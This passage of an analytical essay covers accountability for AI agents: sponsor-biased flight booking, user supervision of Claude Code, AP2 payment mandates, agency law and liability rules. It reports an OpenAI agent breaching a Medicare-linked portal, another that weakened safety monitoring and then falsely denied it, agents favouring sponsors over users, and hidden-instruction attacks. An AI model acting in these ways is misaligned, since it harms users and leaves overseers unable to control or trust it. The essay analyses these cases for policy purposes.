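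| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking the agent to be independent worked worst, perhaps because some models treated the request as role-play. Maier and colleagues credit the comparison table for the best result, but the instruction to make a table also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and this rule did nearly as well without a table. The table's main advantage is that the user can easily check whether the agent followed the rule. In the inspection game, easier checks also lead a self-interested agent to misbehave less.

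A table is useful only if it is complete. In these tests, the agent chose between just two flights, and the researchers measured its choice, not whether its table was accurate. An agent that searches the whole market could leave out the cheapest flight, like the adviser in Auster and Pavoni's model who never mentions the moderate options. The user could ask another company's agent for the same table and look for flights missing from the first.

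A second agent would be most useful against the influence of a sponsor that only the first agent has, and less useful against a bias that both share. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which users should get the more expensive recommendations, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. Two of these models might therefore both recommend business class to a rich traveller.

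## Deployed agents, how people supervise them and who answers for them

Most of the users in those audits were invented and, unlike real people, don't get tired of checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides one of the fullest public records of how real people supervise an agent. By default, it asks its user to approve each action, such as changing a file. The user can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time.

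### Approving, interrupting and looking away

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Experienced users supervised Claude Code differently from new ones:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

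A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. If they had stopped paying attention, we would expect them to have interrupted less often.

Other explanations also fit. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks. Someone who turns on automatic approval can no longer object by refusing a request, so her objections will show up as interruptions even if she objects no more often than before. The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. Everyone in these figures had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

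Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In 32% of interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17% they stopped it because it was slow or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This saves the principal's attention if the agent asks at the right moments. But an agent has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

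People seem to supervise agents least on the work that is hardest to follow. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. However, a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

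A high approval rate is even harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, gives a rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user who refuses all 20, along with 50 harmless ones she doesn't want, has the same 93% approval rate as a bored user who refuses 70 at random and stops one or two of the harmful ones.

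The rate therefore doesn't show whether users trust the agent, whether they have good reason to, or whether they read the requests. A company could find out more by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful user ought to refuse. Airports similarly add images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners check.

Automatic approval can be safer than approval by a bored human, because software can screen each action before it happens. The programmer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, agreed it was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but said Anthropic's version would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worried more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

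Software is also unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see if it works. In medicine or law, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

### One purchase, step by step

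A shopper who lets an agent buy things while she is asleep can't approve each step, so she has to set its limits in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets technical rules for this. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two digitally signed permissions called *mandates*, one for what the agent may buy and one for the payment. An *open* mandate states the limits, and a *closed* one covers a particular purchase.

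Take the shopper who wants a kettle for under $60:

1. Her agent turns the request into two open mandates, stating for example that it may buy one kettle and spend up to $60.
2. A screen that she has reason to trust shows her these limits, and she approves them. This screen must run on ordinary, predictable code, because a language model might misstate what she is signing. The mandates also name the agent's digital key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as is practical.
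3. The agent finds a kettle for $55. The shop sends it a signed record of the item and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a *hash* of the shop's record, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a credential for this purchase.
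6. The shop checks the other mandate against its own record and her limits. Its payment processor confirms that the credential covers this purchase and takes the money, and both issue signed receipts.

If she is present, she can skip the open mandates and approve the $55 kettle herself.

If she later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts can show that she approved a limit of $60, that the agent chose this kettle and that the shop charged the agreed price. If the agent had tried to spend $75, at least one of the other companies should have refused, and the records would help to show which of them failed to. These records are good evidence of *authorisation*, meaning that the agent had permission to make the purchase.

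The record omits the options the agent passed over and any instruction to favour certain sellers, so it would look the same if another shop had been selling the kettle for $40. The companies that check a mandate compare the purchase with the shopper's limits. They can test "under $60", but they can't test "the best value available" unless they also have a trustworthy list of what else was for sale.

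The agent also writes the mandates that the shopper signs. If she asked for a quiet kettle and the agent left that out, her signature would still authorise it to buy a noisy one. The protocol relies on her to notice the omission on the screen, much as Claude Code relies on its users to read its requests.

Even the evidence of authorisation depends on who runs the system. The specification allows one company to play several or all of the roles, so it may be checking its own agent's work. It also allows agent providers on a trusted list to vouch for a mandate in place of the shopper's own credential, so the proof that she consented depends partly on her provider's word.

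The AP2 protocol supplies evidence for deciding who is accountable if a purchase turns out to be fraudulent or wrong, but it leaves that decision to contracts and courts. Rules on how long anyone must keep the evidence are outside its scope.

### Incidents that outsiders learned about late

A payment record reaches several companies, but often only the company that runs an agent has the record of what it did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody disclosed the breach until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

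OpenAI apologised, said the breach was unintentional, and added monitoring that lets its staff stop training when a model misuses the internet. It also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes how the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

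A reporting deadline works only once a company knows that an incident has happened. If the company hasn't noticed, the remedy is better monitoring. A parliamentary committee went further in October and proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, where the experts could report incidents themselves. Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, these include a safety regulator, and none is yet law.

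Investigators can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI could contradict the agent because it had other evidence of what happened. Logs are therefore most useful when the agent can't edit them and somebody else keeps a copy.

### A minister that cannot resign

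In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister responsible for public procurement, a post whose holder is normally accountable. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption.

Parliament can question a human minister, voters can turn against her, and prosecutors can charge her. None of this would affect Diella, the virtual minister. The presidential decree that formed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he formally answers for it. But a bidder who loses a contract still needs to know how the system scored the bids, who chose the criteria and whether anyone changed the result.

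In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. In December a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. These were only accusations, and they concerned the officials rather than Diella's decisions. But using software that can't take bribes doesn't remove the risk of bribery among the people who control it.

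### What agency law assumes about the agent

Human agents also exceed their instructions, and the law has long had rules about who then bears the loss. Suppose a collector sends a dealer to buy a painting for up to $10,000. If he pays $9,000, he has *actual authority* and the contract binds the collector. A contract for $12,000 may still bind her if she led the seller to believe he could spend that much. This is *apparent authority*, and it protects the seller, who couldn't have known about the limit. The collector can then recover her loss from the dealer. If he had neither kind of authority, she owes nothing unless she later accepts the deal, and the seller can claim against the dealer for pretending to have authority.

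These rules rely at several points on an agent who can pay. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, states that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It treats programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, like a van or a telephone. Replacing the dealer with software has roughly these consequences:

| What the agent does | Human agent | AI agent |
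|---|---|---|
| Buys within its instructions | The contract binds the principal | The contract binds the user |
| Exceeds them, but the seller reasonably relied on its authority | The contract binds the principal, who can claim against the agent | It probably binds the user, whose only possible claim is against a company |
| Exceeds them without apparent authority | The seller can claim against the agent | The seller has no agent to claim against |
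| Carelessly injures a stranger | The agent is liable, and usually so is an employer | The stranger must find a person or company at fault, or a defective product |

The first row is fairly settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Businesses also can't easily disown what their software tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

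The last row is less favourable to victims. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if she chose and supervised him carefully. The owner of a tool is generally liable only if she was careless herself. A firm that replaces an employee with an AI agent might owe less for the same mistake, simply because the agent is legally classed as a tool.

Agency law also has rules for agents with several masters. An estate agent who acts for both buyer and seller must tell them both and get their consent. When one employer lends a worker to another, courts may ask which of them had the right to control the act that did the harm. Applying that test to an AI agent means finding out whether the harm came from the developer's training, the operator's system prompt or the user's request. The injured person usually can't see the first two. If two of them contributed, the test may not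 identify a single responsible party.

One way around the problem is to treat the company behind the software as the agent, since a company, unlike its software, can owe duties and pay damages. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

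### California removes an excuse

Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments showed that people who delegate an unfair decision can shift much of the blame to whoever carries it out. But under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Under the law, the injured person still has to prove her case, for example by showing that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, or that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. A shop might blame the developer for a bad model, and the developer might blame the shop for a bad system prompt. The law prevents both from blaming the agent but doesn't divide the loss between them.

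Many criminal offences require intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose software did something nobody asked for. One option the Australian review put forward is a "failure to prevent" offence, which Britain and Australia already have for bribery. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the company intended the bribe, and the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent one.

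### Who can see the fault and correct it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. For an AI agent, the candidates are the user, the *deployer* (the business that offers her the agent and usually writes its system prompt) and the developer:

| | What they can usually see | What they can correct |
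|---|---|---|
| User | Her request and the result | Her instructions and limits, and whether to delegate |
| Deployer | Whole sessions, its own system prompt, customers' complaints | The prompt, the agent's permissions and its commercial ties |
| Developer | Training, tests and requests from many deployers | The model itself, for everyone at once |

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same model, and each handles 1,000 purchases a year. A fault in the model costs the buyer $50 in 1% of purchases, or 50 cents per purchase on average. To find it, buyers would have to spend $2 worth of their time on each purchase, or each shop would have to spend $3,000 on testing. The developer could remove it for $100,000.

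If buyers bear the loss, they won't check, because checking costs more than it saves. If the shops are liable, each will pay $500 a year in compensation rather than $3,000 for testing. Together they will pay $500,000 a year for a fault that the developer could have removed for $100,000. Of the three parties, only the developer would have enough reason to act alone if it were liable.

In principle the shops could use their contracts to make the developer pay. But the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that liability tends to pass from developers to deployers. It said that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on, and that deployers often have less power and less ability to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In November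 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed liability and redress, as well as mandatory incident reporting, among ten gaps in AI regulation.

Developers shouldn't be liable for everything their agents do. If a shop's system prompt tells the agent to favour a sponsor, the shop can easily delete that line, while the developer may never notice it. Anthropic says that it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions, so it sees single actions, while a deployer can see the whole conversation. A developer liable for every misuse might also restrict its agents so heavily that they become less useful to everyone. Users should share responsibility too: someone who turns an agent's dial towards "maximize profit" should answer for the cheating this encourages.

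The Medicare breach is a simpler case. OpenAI responded by giving staff more power to stop training, which suggests that no outside customer was directing the agent. The portal's operator could have protected its files better, but only OpenAI could correct the agent.

In mixed cases, a court has to know where the fault was before it can apply Calabresi's principle, but the person harmed is often the least able to find out. One remedy is to let her claim against any of the companies involved and leave them to divide the cost among themselves, since they hold the records. Another is to make missing evidence count against the company that should have it.

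The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The buyer who paid $15 too much for a kettle would have to rely on other laws, and would first have to find out that she had overpaid.
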